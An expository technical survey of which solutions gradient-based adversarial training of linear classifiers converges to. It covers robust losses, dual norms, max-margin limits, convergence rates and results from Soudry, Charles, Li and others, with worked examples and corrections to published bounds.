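# Which solutions gradient-based adversarial training converges to

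## Background up to 2018: margins, dual norms and the solution that ordinary training finds

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Ordinary training adjusts the model to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the training examples. Adversarial training first moves each example, within a fixed radius, to the point where the loss is highest, then lowers the loss there. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early example of the problem, a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate but got 99% of them wrong when each pixel was shifted by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction.

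Many models often fit the training data and its perturbed copies equally well. The training algorithm still ends up at one of them, and its tendency to reach that one, even though the loss doesn't favor it, is called implicit bias. Theorists only partly understand which solutions this bias leads to in neural networks, but they can determine them exactly for linear classifiers, and by 2018 they had done so for ordinary training.

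### A loss with no lowest point

A binary linear classifier with weight vector w labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the inner product ⟨w,x⟩. If y is the true label, the score y⟨w,x⟩ is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The data are linearly separable when some w gives every training example a positive score.

Most of the theory uses one of two losses. For a score s, the exponential loss is $e^{-s}$ and the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$; the two are nearly equal when s is large. Both keep falling as the score grows, but neither reaches zero. If w separates the examples, multiplying it by ten changes no predictions but makes every score ten times larger, so the loss drops. The exponential loss on an example with score 1, for instance, falls from 0.37 to 0.000045. Because w can always be scaled up again to lower the loss further, no finite w minimizes the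 loss on separable data.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough step drives the loss to zero, and that the length of the weight vector w therefore grows without bound. Only the direction of w, the vector divided by its length, can converge, and predictions depend only on that direction. When the inputs have more coordinates than there are examples, infinitely many directions can label the training set correctly, as Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, and some of them do much better on new data than others.

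### What a perturbation can do to a linear score

A perturbation norm, written ℓp, and a radius ε define how far an example may move. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 lets every pixel of an image change by up to 0.1 at once.

Suppose a perturbation δ moves x to x + δ. Because the inner product is linear, the score changes by y⟨w,δ⟩, whatever x happens to be. The worst perturbation is the one that makes this change as negative as possible. How negative that is depends on the dual norm of w, defined as the most that a perturbation of size one can add to the inner product:

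$$\|w\|_{p^*} = \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le 1}\langle w,\delta\rangle, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1 .$$

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Scaling δ up to size ε scales the effect by ε, and flipping the sign of δ flips the sign of the effect, so the label makes no difference to the size of the damage. The lowest score within reach is exactly

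$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle = y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}.$$

Take w = (3, −4), x = (2, −1), y = +1 and ε = 0.5. The clean score is 6 + 4 = 10.

| | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Dual norm of w | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Worst δ | (−0.3, 0.4) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Drop in score | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 |
| Worst score | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Distance from x to the boundary | 10 / 5 = 2 | 10 / 7 ≈ 1.43 |

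The ℓ2 perturbation points directly opposite to w. The ℓ∞ perturbation moves every coordinate by the maximum allowed amount, against the sign of its weight, regardless of the weight's size. The difference is modest in two dimensions but large in an image with thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that, for weights of a given average size, the change that the ℓ∞ perturbation causes in the model's output grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. They attributed the fragility of even linear models to this growth.

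The last row of the table gives the ε at which the worst score falls to zero. This value, $y\langle w,x\rangle/\|w\|_{p^*}$, is the ℓp distance from a correctly classified point to the decision boundary. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a similar closed form, valid for any norm, to project points onto a plane. The ℓp margin of a classifier is the smallest distance from a training point to the boundary. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) defines γp as the largest margin that any linear classifier can reach. If ε is below γp, the data are robustly separable, meaning that a single linear classifier can label all the data correctly under every allowed perturbation.

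Because both losses fall as the score rises, the perturbation that minimizes the score also maximizes the loss. So the robust loss, the average loss at the worst allowed perturbations, needs no search at all. For n examples and a loss function ℓ it is

$$L_{\text{rob}}(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the p = ∞ case for logistic regression in 2014, but their printed formula multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y, which gives it the wrong sign for negative examples. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) gives the ℓ2 case, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) states the result for an arbitrary norm.

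The formula looks like ordinary training plus a penalty on large weights, but the norm is inside the loss. On robustly separable data, the robust loss goes to zero as a w with a margin above ε grows without limit, whereas a penalty added outside the loss would keep increasing. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a difference in practice with a small neural network for handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, while an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% training error.

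The clean loss is convex and smooth. The robust loss is still convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, but it is no longer smooth. With ℓ2 perturbations it has a kink at w = 0, and with ℓ∞ perturbations it has one wherever an entry of w is zero.

### The training loop

Outside the linear case, the maximum loss over allowed perturbations has no closed form and must be computed numerically. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates adversarial training as minimizing this maximum over the model's parameters θ. The algorithm alternates between the inner maximization and the outer minimization.

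1. For each example in the current batch, find a perturbation δ of size at most ε that makes the loss as high as possible.
2. Hold those perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed examples, and take one descent step.
3. Repeat with fresh perturbations for the updated model.

The cheapest method for the inner step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, designed for ℓ∞ perturbations. It takes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves once by the full radius:

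$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier, the signs are those of −yw, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. For a neural network, FGSM only estimates it from the slope at x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. If a step leaves the ball of radius ε, PGD moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

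The quality of the inner step matters greatly. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images but 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones. The same architecture trained on PGD examples reached 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. The team also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that PGD comes about as close to the inner maximum as gradient-based methods can, although there could still be an isolated perturbation with much higher loss that no run found.

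### Danskin's theorem and the outer step

Step 2 treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the parameters. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, which covers functions of the form φ(θ) = max over δ of g(θ, δ). The theorem assumes that the set of allowed δ is closed and bounded, and that g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with θ and δ. If a single δ attains the maximum, the gradient of φ is the gradient of g with that δ held fixed. If several δ tie, φ can have a kink, and its slope in a direction h is the largest slope of g in that direction among the tied δ.

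An appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states that when g is convex in θ for every fixed δ, the gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient of φ. A subgradient is the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph of φ at θ and never rises above it. The exponential and logistic losses of a linear classifier meet this condition, so adversarial training of such a classifier is subgradient descent on the robust loss, as Charles and colleagues note. With ℓ2 perturbations, the worst perturbation is unique except at w = 0, so training is plain gradient descent everywhere else.

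A subgradient step can raise the loss. For example, the absolute value |θ| is the maximum of δθ over δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every δ ties, and the gradient for δ = 1 is 1, but a step in the opposite direction raises |θ|. Mądry and colleagues overlooked this in a corollary stating that the negative gradient at any maximizer, unless it is zero, lowers the robust loss. Their proof showed that the loss rises along the gradient, but when maximizers tie, the loss need not fall in the opposite direction. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). The error matters little for convex problems, because a short enough subgradient step still brings the parameters closer to any point with a lower loss, even if the loss temporarily rises.

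Neural networks have no such guarantee. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that common network components break the theorem's smoothness assumption and that PGD only approximates the maximizer. They relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. Latorre and colleagues built a method that chooses better update directions and gains robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10, but standard PGD training still performed better for networks with ReLU activations and batch normalization, and they had no theory to explain why.

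### Where ordinary training ends up

With ε = 0 the loop is ordinary gradient descent, and the question is which separating direction it approaches. Soudry and colleagues answered it for losses with an exponential tail. From any starting point, with any sufficiently small fixed step, the weights after t steps have the form

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. Requiring fixed scores from the shortest possible vector is the same as requiring the largest scores from a vector of fixed length, so ŵ points in the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. This is the classifier that a support vector machine, an older method, finds by maximizing the margin explicitly. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows at most like log log t for the rest. The conference version of 2018 covered only the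 first case; the journal version covers both.

This happens because of how the exponential loss weights the examples. Each gradient step adds to w a sum of the vectors yx, each weighted by $e^{-s}$, where s is the example's current score. Suppose one example has a score of 1 per unit length of w and another has a score of 1.5. When w has length 2, the example nearer the boundary has about 2.7 times the weight of the other. At length 20, it has about 22,000 times the weight. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary contribute almost all of the gradient, and w becomes a combination of those examples alone. If w leans too far towards one of them, another becomes the nearest and dominates the gradient, which moves w back. The point where these effects balance satisfies the first-order conditions for the maximum-margin problem, and because that problem is convex, any point that satisfies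 them is optimal.

The same weights explain why convergence is slow. Steps get smaller as the scores rise. The smallest score, s, grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-s}$, so s grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/t. The bounded remainder ρ(t) shrinks only relative to log t, so the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t. Halving the error means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues checked this on a small dataset in the plane whose nearest points are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), with their mirror images in the other class. The best direction is the diagonal, with a margin of √2. The loss fell at the predicted rate, while the angle to the diagonal shrank only logarithmically.

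They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and its validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory can explain the rising validation loss, because longer weight vectors increase the loss on the remaining mistakes without adding new ones. But the network is not linear and the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so the result illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

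The theorem depends on the algorithm and the loss. In the same paper, Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate's step, separated the data but did not approach the ℓ2 max-margin direction. Vardi notes that losses with a polynomial tail also have a different bias.

The classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin is not always the most robust to perturbations measured in other norms. With a single positive example at (2, 1), ordinary training turns w towards (2, 1). This direction has the largest possible ℓ2 margin, about 2.24, but its ℓ∞ margin is only 5/3, while the direction (1, 0) has an ℓ∞ margin of 2. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 1.8 can therefore make the ordinarily trained classifier misclassify the example, but not the classifier with direction (1, 0). Li and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial training changes the direction in such cases. With ℓ2 perturbations smaller than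 γ2, it keeps the direction and changes the speed of convergence.

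## 2019: How many steps adversarial training needs to reach a given margin

Small ℓ2 perturbations leave the final direction unchanged, so speed is the only advantage adversarial training can offer there. Charles and colleagues measured speed as the number of steps until the classifier's ℓ2 margin on the training data reaches ε, the radius of the training perturbations. They assumed that ε is smaller than γ2, the largest possible ℓ2 margin. Below, γ stands for γ2.

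The number of steps depends on how the algorithm uses the perturbed examples. It is polynomial in 1/(γ − ε) if the algorithm takes small gradient steps. If the algorithm refits the classifier from scratch in every round, it can take exponentially many steps in the number of input coordinates d, even though each new classifier correctly labels every example seen so far.

### Refitting to every example seen so far

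In the refitting version, each round perturbs every training example in the direction that is worst for the current classifier and adds the results to a growing pool that includes the clean examples. A solver then returns a new classifier that separates the whole pool. Such a classifier always exists, because the max-margin classifier separates the pool with a margin of at least γ − ε. Usually there are many, and the solver may return any of them.

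Charles and colleagues built their bad case from two examples, a positive one at γv and a negative one at −γv, where v is a unit vector. The best classifier is v itself. Suppose that in round t the solver returns this one instead:

$$w_t=\frac{m}{\gamma}\,v+\sqrt{1-\frac{m^2}{\gamma^2}}\;u_t ,$$

where u_t is a unit vector perpendicular to v, and m is a small number, below ε. Whatever u_t is, this classifier labels both clean examples correctly with a margin of exactly m. The attack on an earlier classifier w_i moved the positive example to γv − εw_i. Working out the inner product shows that w_t labels this point correctly as long as

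$$\langle u_t,u_i\rangle<\theta,\qquad \theta=\frac{m(\gamma^2-\varepsilon m)}{\varepsilon(\gamma^2-m^2)} .$$

The negative example gives the same condition. So the solver can keep returning classifiers with margin m as long as it can find another unit vector whose inner products with all the earlier ones are below θ. A set of unit vectors separated in this way is called a spherical code.

For γ = 1, ε = 0.5 and m = 0.1, θ is about 0.19, so any two of the vectors must be at least 79 degrees apart. With three input coordinates the vectors lie on a circle, which fits only four. Many more fit in high dimensions, because most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. Each vector rules out a cap that covers at most a fraction $e^{-(d-1)\theta^2/2}$ of the sphere, so the solver can pick at least $e^{(d-1)\theta^2/2}$ vectors before the caps cover the sphere. With 1,001 coordinates that is about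 100 million rounds, all with a margin of 0.1 when a margin of 1 was available. Charles and colleagues used random projections to prove a similar bound of $\tfrac12\exp\big(c(d-1)m^2/(\gamma+m)^2\big)$ rounds for some constant c.

This is a worst case over solvers. A support vector machine would return v in the first round.

In a companion paper by an overlapping group, *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem with random perturbations. When they added N random points at distance r from the training examples, the worst classifier that still separated all the data had a margin of at most roughly $r\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$, so guaranteeing a margin close to r takes exponentially many points in the dimension d. If the max-margin boundary is already known, d + 1 chosen points are enough to force every separator to have the maximum margin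 γ. Polynomially many random points can guarantee a constant fraction of γ if r is much larger than γ but small enough that the data remain separable.

Robust learning is still possible with an arbitrary solver. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) gives a procedure that learns robustly by calling any non-robust learner as a black box. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of allowed perturbations per example, and a lower bound shows that this logarithmic dependence is unavoidable.

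### The perceptron on perturbed examples

Gradient steps avoid the bad case, and for the perceptron the proof is short. The perceptron is a learning rule from the 1950s that changes w only when it meets a misclassified example, by adding yx. To run it on perturbed examples, start from w = 0 and assume that every x has length at most 1. Write w̄ for w/‖w‖, or for zero when w = 0. The worst ℓ2 perturbation moves x to x − yεw̄. The rule becomes:

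- if the worst score y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖ is zero or negative, replace w with w + yx − εw̄;
- otherwise leave w alone and look at another example.

Charles and colleagues proved that this rule makes at most

$$T\le\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

updates, after which the margin is at least ε. The proof follows two quantities, using a unit vector w* that has margin γ.

Each update adds ⟨yx,w*⟩ − ε⟨w̄,w*⟩ to the inner product ⟨w,w*⟩. The first term is at least γ by the choice of w*, and ⟨w̄,w*⟩ is at most 1 because neither vector is longer than 1. So each update adds at least γ − ε, and after T updates ⟨w,w*⟩ ≥ T(γ − ε).

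The length of w grows more slowly. Expanding the square gives

$$\|w+yx-\varepsilon\bar w\|^2=\|w\|^2+2\big(y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|\big)+\|yx-\varepsilon\bar w\|^2 .$$

The middle term is zero or negative, since otherwise there would have been no update. The last term is at most (1 + ε)², so ‖w‖ ≤ √T(1 + ε) after T updates.

The inner product of w with a unit vector cannot exceed the length of w, so T(γ − ε) ≤ √T(1 + ε). Dividing by √T(γ − ε) and squaring gives the bound. Once no example triggers an update, every worst score is positive, so every training example is more than ε from the boundary.

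For γ = 1, the bound is 9 updates at ε = 0.5 and 361 at ε = 0.9. The bound grows as ε approaches γ, but in this case it is far higher than the number of updates needed. Examples of length at most 1 can have a margin of 1 only if yx = w* for all of them, and then the first update already reaches w*. For γ = 0.2, the ordinary perceptron (ε = 0) makes at most 25 updates, and the bound rises to 121 at ε = 0.1 and 3,481 at ε = 0.18.

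Neither d nor the number of examples n appears in the bound. On the two-point dataset, the perceptron finishes after one update, whereas the refitting procedure could run for 100 million rounds. A refitted classifier can jump to a direction nearly perpendicular to the last one, which the perceptron can't do because w is the sum of all its updates and every update has a positive component along w*. The bound counts only updates, and finding the next example that triggers one can take up to n inspections.

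### Logistic regression

For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues again took examples of length at most 1 and started from w = 0. The first step has size 1, and every later step size η satisfies

$$\eta_j\le\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}+(1+\varepsilon)^2\right)^{-1}.$$

Full-batch gradient descent on the perturbed examples then satisfies, for all t ≥ 2,

$$L_{\text{rob}}(w_t)\le\frac1t+\frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\eta_j}\left(\frac14+\frac{\ln^2 t}{(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2}\right).$$

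With a constant step size, the robust loss is of order ln²(t)/t, whereas general theory for convex functions with kinks guarantees only 1/√t. The faster rate is possible because the ℓ2 robust loss has only one kink, at w = 0. The first step moves w away from zero, and as with the perceptron, every later step has a positive component along w*. After the first step, w therefore stays at least (γ − ε)/2 from zero, where the curvature of the loss is at most the quantity in brackets in the step-size condition.

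The rest of the proof is standard for smooth convex functions. It compares w_t with the vector w* ln(t)/(γ − ε), whose robust loss is at most 1/t. The robust loss at w_t exceeds that of any comparison vector by at most a term that grows with the squared distance to that vector and shrinks with the sum of the step sizes. The ln²(t) comes from the squared length of the comparison vector. Charles and colleagues adapted the method from Ji and Telgarsky's analysis of ordinary training in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018).

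The loss bound implies a margin bound. If the average robust loss is at most ln(2)/n, no example has a robust loss above ln 2, so no worst score is negative and the margin is at least ε. Reaching this loss takes about n/(η(γ − ε)²) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, the average of the weight vectors also reaches margin ε with high probability after polynomially many steps.

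Both counts grow more like (γ − ε)⁻³ than the (γ − ε)⁻² in Charles and colleagues' summary. In the full-batch case, this is because the largest allowed η shrinks in proportion to γ − ε. In the stochastic case, the formal corollary has the third power, contrary to the sentence that follows it. The guarantees are also loose. With 100 examples, γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the full-batch bound guarantees a margin of 0.1 only after about 12 million steps.

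With ℓ∞ perturbations, the robust loss has many more kinks. Feng and Paudice (2026) proved in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that no single rate for the loss holds here across all robustly separable datasets.

### Whether ordinary training has to be slow

Charles and colleagues set these polynomial counts against an exponential lower bound for ordinary gradient descent. Their example has a single data point, x = (1, 0) with y = +1, and a starting vector (0, c) that is perpendicular to it. Every gradient is a multiple of x, so the second weight stays at c forever. The first weight, a, grows only logarithmically, with a ≤ ln(t + 1) after t steps of size 1. The margin is a/√(a² + c²), which reaches ε only when a is at least εc/√(1 − ε²). Ordinary training therefore needs at least

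$$t\ge\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon c}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}\right)-1$$

steps. The published theorem has the larger bound exp(c/(1 − ε)), which is wrong. The last line of its proof replaces εc/√(1 − ε²) with c/(1 − ε) as if the latter were smaller, and it is always larger. Running the two methods on this example, both with steps of size 1, shows how far off the published bound is:

| c | ε | Published minimum for ordinary training | Steps ordinary training takes | Steps adversarial training takes |
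|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 22,027 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | about 3 × 10⁴³ | over 900 million | 13 |

The last row shows that the methods still differ. Ordinary gradients cannot shrink the useless second weight, so training has to reduce its relative effect by making the first weight very large. Adversarial gradients contain the extra term −εw̄, which pushes every component of w toward zero, including the useless one.

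But the example depends entirely on its starting point. Ordinary training on this data point reaches the best direction in one step from w = 0, which is where the guarantee for adversarial training starts. The example uses one data point and a deliberately bad start, so it shows only that some ordinary runs are extremely slow. It also compares the two methods from different starting points.

Soudry and colleagues gave better evidence. They showed that, from any starting point, the gap between the current margin and γ shrinks at least as fast as 1/log t, and they constructed a case in which it shrinks essentially no faster. At that rate, reducing the gap to γ − ε, which means reaching a margin of ε, takes a number of steps exponential in 1/(γ − ε), as Charles and colleagues claimed. This is still a worst case, and it assumes fixed step sizes. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence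 of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, made the steps larger as the gradients vanished. With the exponential loss, the gap then shrinks as log(t)/√t on clean data, so ordinary training can also reach a margin of ε in polynomially many steps. The exponential advantage of adversarial training therefore remains only when both methods use fixed step sizes.

### The experiments

Charles and colleagues compared the methods on two small datasets, with ε set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For the first, which was synthetic, they drew 50 points from each of two circles of radius 1 centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and added the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) so that γ is exactly 1. They started from the vector (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the best direction, as in their lower bound. They wrote that other reasonable starting points gave similar results. For the second, they took two species from Iris, a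 set of flower measurements, that a line can separate with a margin of about 1.22, and started from random weights.

On both datasets, adversarial training reached a margin of ε quickly and then slowed down, while ordinary training generally took much longer to reach the same margin. Larger values of ε mostly gave larger margins at any given step. Stochastic training behaved much like full-batch training, but its margin was noisier on Iris. The random starts on Iris make the result more convincing than the lower bound alone. However, the team tuned each run's step size for robust loss at that run's ε, not for margin, and measured margins only on the training data.

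Adversarial training also lowered the clean training loss faster than ordinary training did, although it was not minimizing that loss. A rough calculation explains why. Once w points in the best direction, its lowest score on the perturbed examples is (γ − ε)‖w‖, and training makes this score grow like ln t. The length of w therefore grows like ln(t)/(γ − ε), and the lowest clean score grows like γ ln(t)/(γ − ε). For γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the clean loss falls like 1/t², compared with 1/t in ordinary training.

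The slowdown after margin ε is a matter of how fast the direction itself converges, which Li and colleagues studied the same year.

### When both sides play best responses

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyzed a version of adversarial training that, unlike the refitting procedure, discards old perturbations. They treated it as a game in which an attacker picks the perturbations that most damage the current classifier, and a defender then picks the classifier that does best on those perturbations alone.

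Their model differs from that of Charles and colleagues in several other ways. The perturbations are ℓ∞. The defender minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s) for a score s, plus a penalty on ‖w‖², so the optimal weights are finite. The loss is averaged over a whole distribution rather than a training set, and there may be no classifier that labels all the perturbed data correctly. Given the label y, the input coordinates are independent, and coordinate i has mean yμ_i. Balcan and colleagues call a coordinate non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε, because a perturbation can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

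That reversal causes the problem. Suppose a coordinate has μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. If its weight is positive, the attacker shifts its mean for positive examples from 0.01 to −0.01. The coordinate then points to the opposite label, so the defender's best response is a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the mean up to 0.03, and the defender returns to a positive or zero weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that this happens to every non-robust coordinate. The weights never converge if there are enough such coordinates, each with ε more than twice its mean, and the penalty is large enough.

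The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust coordinate by exactly its mean, so that the coordinate carries no average information about the label, and the defender gives it zero weight. Every equilibrium has the same classifier. Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the robust loss and minimizing it directly also gives these coordinates zero weight. The failure therefore comes from alternating best responses, not from the objective. A perturbation computed for the current w gives a valid direction for a small step, but it does not reliably show where the minimum is.

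In a synthetic test with 2,000 dimensions, one coordinate agreed with the label 70% of the time, and each of the others was weak and non-robust. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under perturbation. Direct minimization reached 70% on both, which is what the one robust coordinate allows. In a second test, linear classifiers were trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with direct minimization and 20% with alternating training.

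They then varied the number of gradient steps the defender took before the attacker moved again. With a single step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. One extra step lowered the alternating method's robust accuracy by about 10%, and two extra steps by almost 20% in total. The usual training loop, which computes fresh perturbations after every step, is the single-step case.

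## 2019 to 2020: The direction that adversarial training converges to on separable data

On separable data, the usual training loop settles on a single direction instead of cycling. Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved which direction the loop approaches. They used the exponential loss, started from w = 0, and assumed that ε is below γp, so that the data are robustly separable. (If ε is above γp, the robust loss has a finite minimizer, and the weights no longer grow without bound.)

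Their answer depends on the robust margin of w, which is its smallest score over all training examples and all allowed perturbations, divided by its ℓ2 length:

$$\rho(w)=\frac{\min_i\, y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_2}.$$

On separable data, adversarial training with small enough steps converges to the robust max-margin direction, which is the unit vector with the largest robust margin. The norm in the numerator of the robust margin comes from the attack, and the ℓ2 norm in the denominator comes from gradient descent, as in ordinary training.

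With ℓ2 perturbations the two norms are the same, so the robust margin of any w is its ℓ2 margin minus ε. Subtracting ε from every margin doesn't change which direction has the largest one, so the limit is the ordinary ℓ2 max-margin direction for every ε below γ2.

With ℓ∞ perturbations, the amount subtracted depends on the direction. It is ε for a vector with one nonzero entry, but ε√d for a vector whose d entries all have the same size. A larger ε therefore favors directions with their weight on few coordinates.

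The robust max-margin direction also solves a problem that looks like the one for a support vector machine:

$$\min_w \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge 1+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\ \text{ for all } i.$$

The constraint requires a score of at least 1 after the worst perturbation. As in ordinary training, minimizing the length at a fixed score is equivalent to maximizing the margin.

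### Why gradient descent ends up there

Write z_i for y_i x_i, and s_i for the worst score of example i. One step of adversarial training with step size η adds

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i e^{-s_i}\,(z_i-\varepsilon g)$$

to w. Here g is the gradient of the norm ‖w‖p*, or a subgradient where the norm has a kink. It depends only on the direction of w. For ℓ∞ perturbations, g is just the vector of signs of w.

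Suppose the direction of w settles down, and g with it. As w grows, the examples with the lowest worst scores take over the sum, for the same reason as in ordinary training. In the limit, w is proportional to a combination of the vectors z_i − εg for those examples alone. Rescaling w so that the lowest worst score is exactly 1 gives

$$w=\sum_i a_i(z_i-\varepsilon g),\qquad a_i\ge0,$$

where a_i is zero unless example i meets its constraint with equality. These are the first-order conditions of the problem above. The gradient of ½‖w‖² is w, and at an optimum the gradients of the active constraints have to balance it. The problem is convex and has a single solution, so a vector that meets the conditions must be that solution.

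This derivation assumes that the direction converges. Li and colleagues prove that it does by comparing how fast the loss falls with how far w moves. Let u be the robust max-margin direction and ρ* its robust margin. The perturbations computed against the current w are all within the allowed set, so u gives every perturbed example a score of at least ρ*. The gradient of the robust loss L therefore has length at least ρ*L. Each small step then lowers log L by at least ρ* times the distance that w moves, apart from corrections whose total stays bounded.

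After w has moved a total distance D, every worst score is therefore at least ρ*D − log n − C for some constant C. The log n term appears because L is an average over n examples, and one example could account for all of L. Since the length of w is at most D, dividing the score by the length shows that the robust margin of w is within (log n + C)/‖w‖ of the best possible value.

Since ‖w‖ grows at least like log t, this gives the rate in the theorem:

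$$1-\cos(w_t,u)=O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{\log t}\right).$$

For small angles, 1 minus the cosine is about half the squared angle, so the angle shrinks only like √(log n/log t), slower than the 1/log t that Soudry and colleagues proved for ordinary training. At least for ℓ2 perturbations, the difference comes from the proof technique, because the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t there too.

The theorem has two other weaknesses. The largest step size it allows shrinks exponentially in ε√d and goes to zero as p goes to infinity. For ℓ∞, which practitioners use most, Li and colleagues replaced each absolute value |w_j| in the ℓ1 norm with the smooth function √(w_j² + λ) and proved convergence for each λ > 0. They then wrote that it is "natural to conclude" the same for λ = 0, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, because the step size in that proof also goes to zero as λ does.

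The conclusion is still correct. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues proved it in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, under any ℓp perturbation. Feng and Paudice (2026) proved it for gradient descent with ℓ∞ perturbations and any constant step size.

### A mixture of two norms

Li and colleagues also describe the limit without mentioning perturbations. It points in the same direction as the solution of

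$$\min_w \|w\|_2+\mu\|w\|_{p^*}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

for some weight μ > 0. They left μ unspecified, but the first-order conditions determine it. Take the inner product of both sides of w = Σ a_i(z_i − εg) with w. Every example that contributes has a worst score of 1, so the right side becomes the sum of the a_i, and that sum equals ‖w‖². Substituting this back and dividing by ‖w‖ gives

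$$\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}+\varepsilon\|w\|_2\,g=\sum_i \frac{a_i}{\|w\|_2}\,z_i .$$

The left side is the gradient of ‖w‖₂ + μ‖w‖p* with μ = ε‖w‖₂. The shortest vector that reaches a worst score of 1 has length 1/ρ*, so

$$\mu=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^*}.$$

At ε = 0 the weight μ is zero, and only the ℓ2 norm matters. As ε rises towards γp, the robust margin ρ* falls to zero and μ goes to infinity, so the ℓp* norm dominates. The ℓp margin of the limit direction never decreases as ε increases, and its ℓ2 margin never increases.

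The mixture is a norm, so the limit is a max-margin classifier in the usual sense, with distances measured in the dual of the mixture. For ℓ∞ perturbations in the plane, the points at distance 1 from the origin in that dual norm form a square with rounded corners. The shape is a circle at ε = 0 and becomes more square as ε grows.

### Why the limit is not simply the ℓp max-margin classifier

In general, gradient descent in ℓp adversarial training approaches the classifier with the largest ℓp margin only as ε approaches γp. So ℓ∞ training need not find the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ margin, even though ordinary training finds the one with the largest ℓ2 margin.

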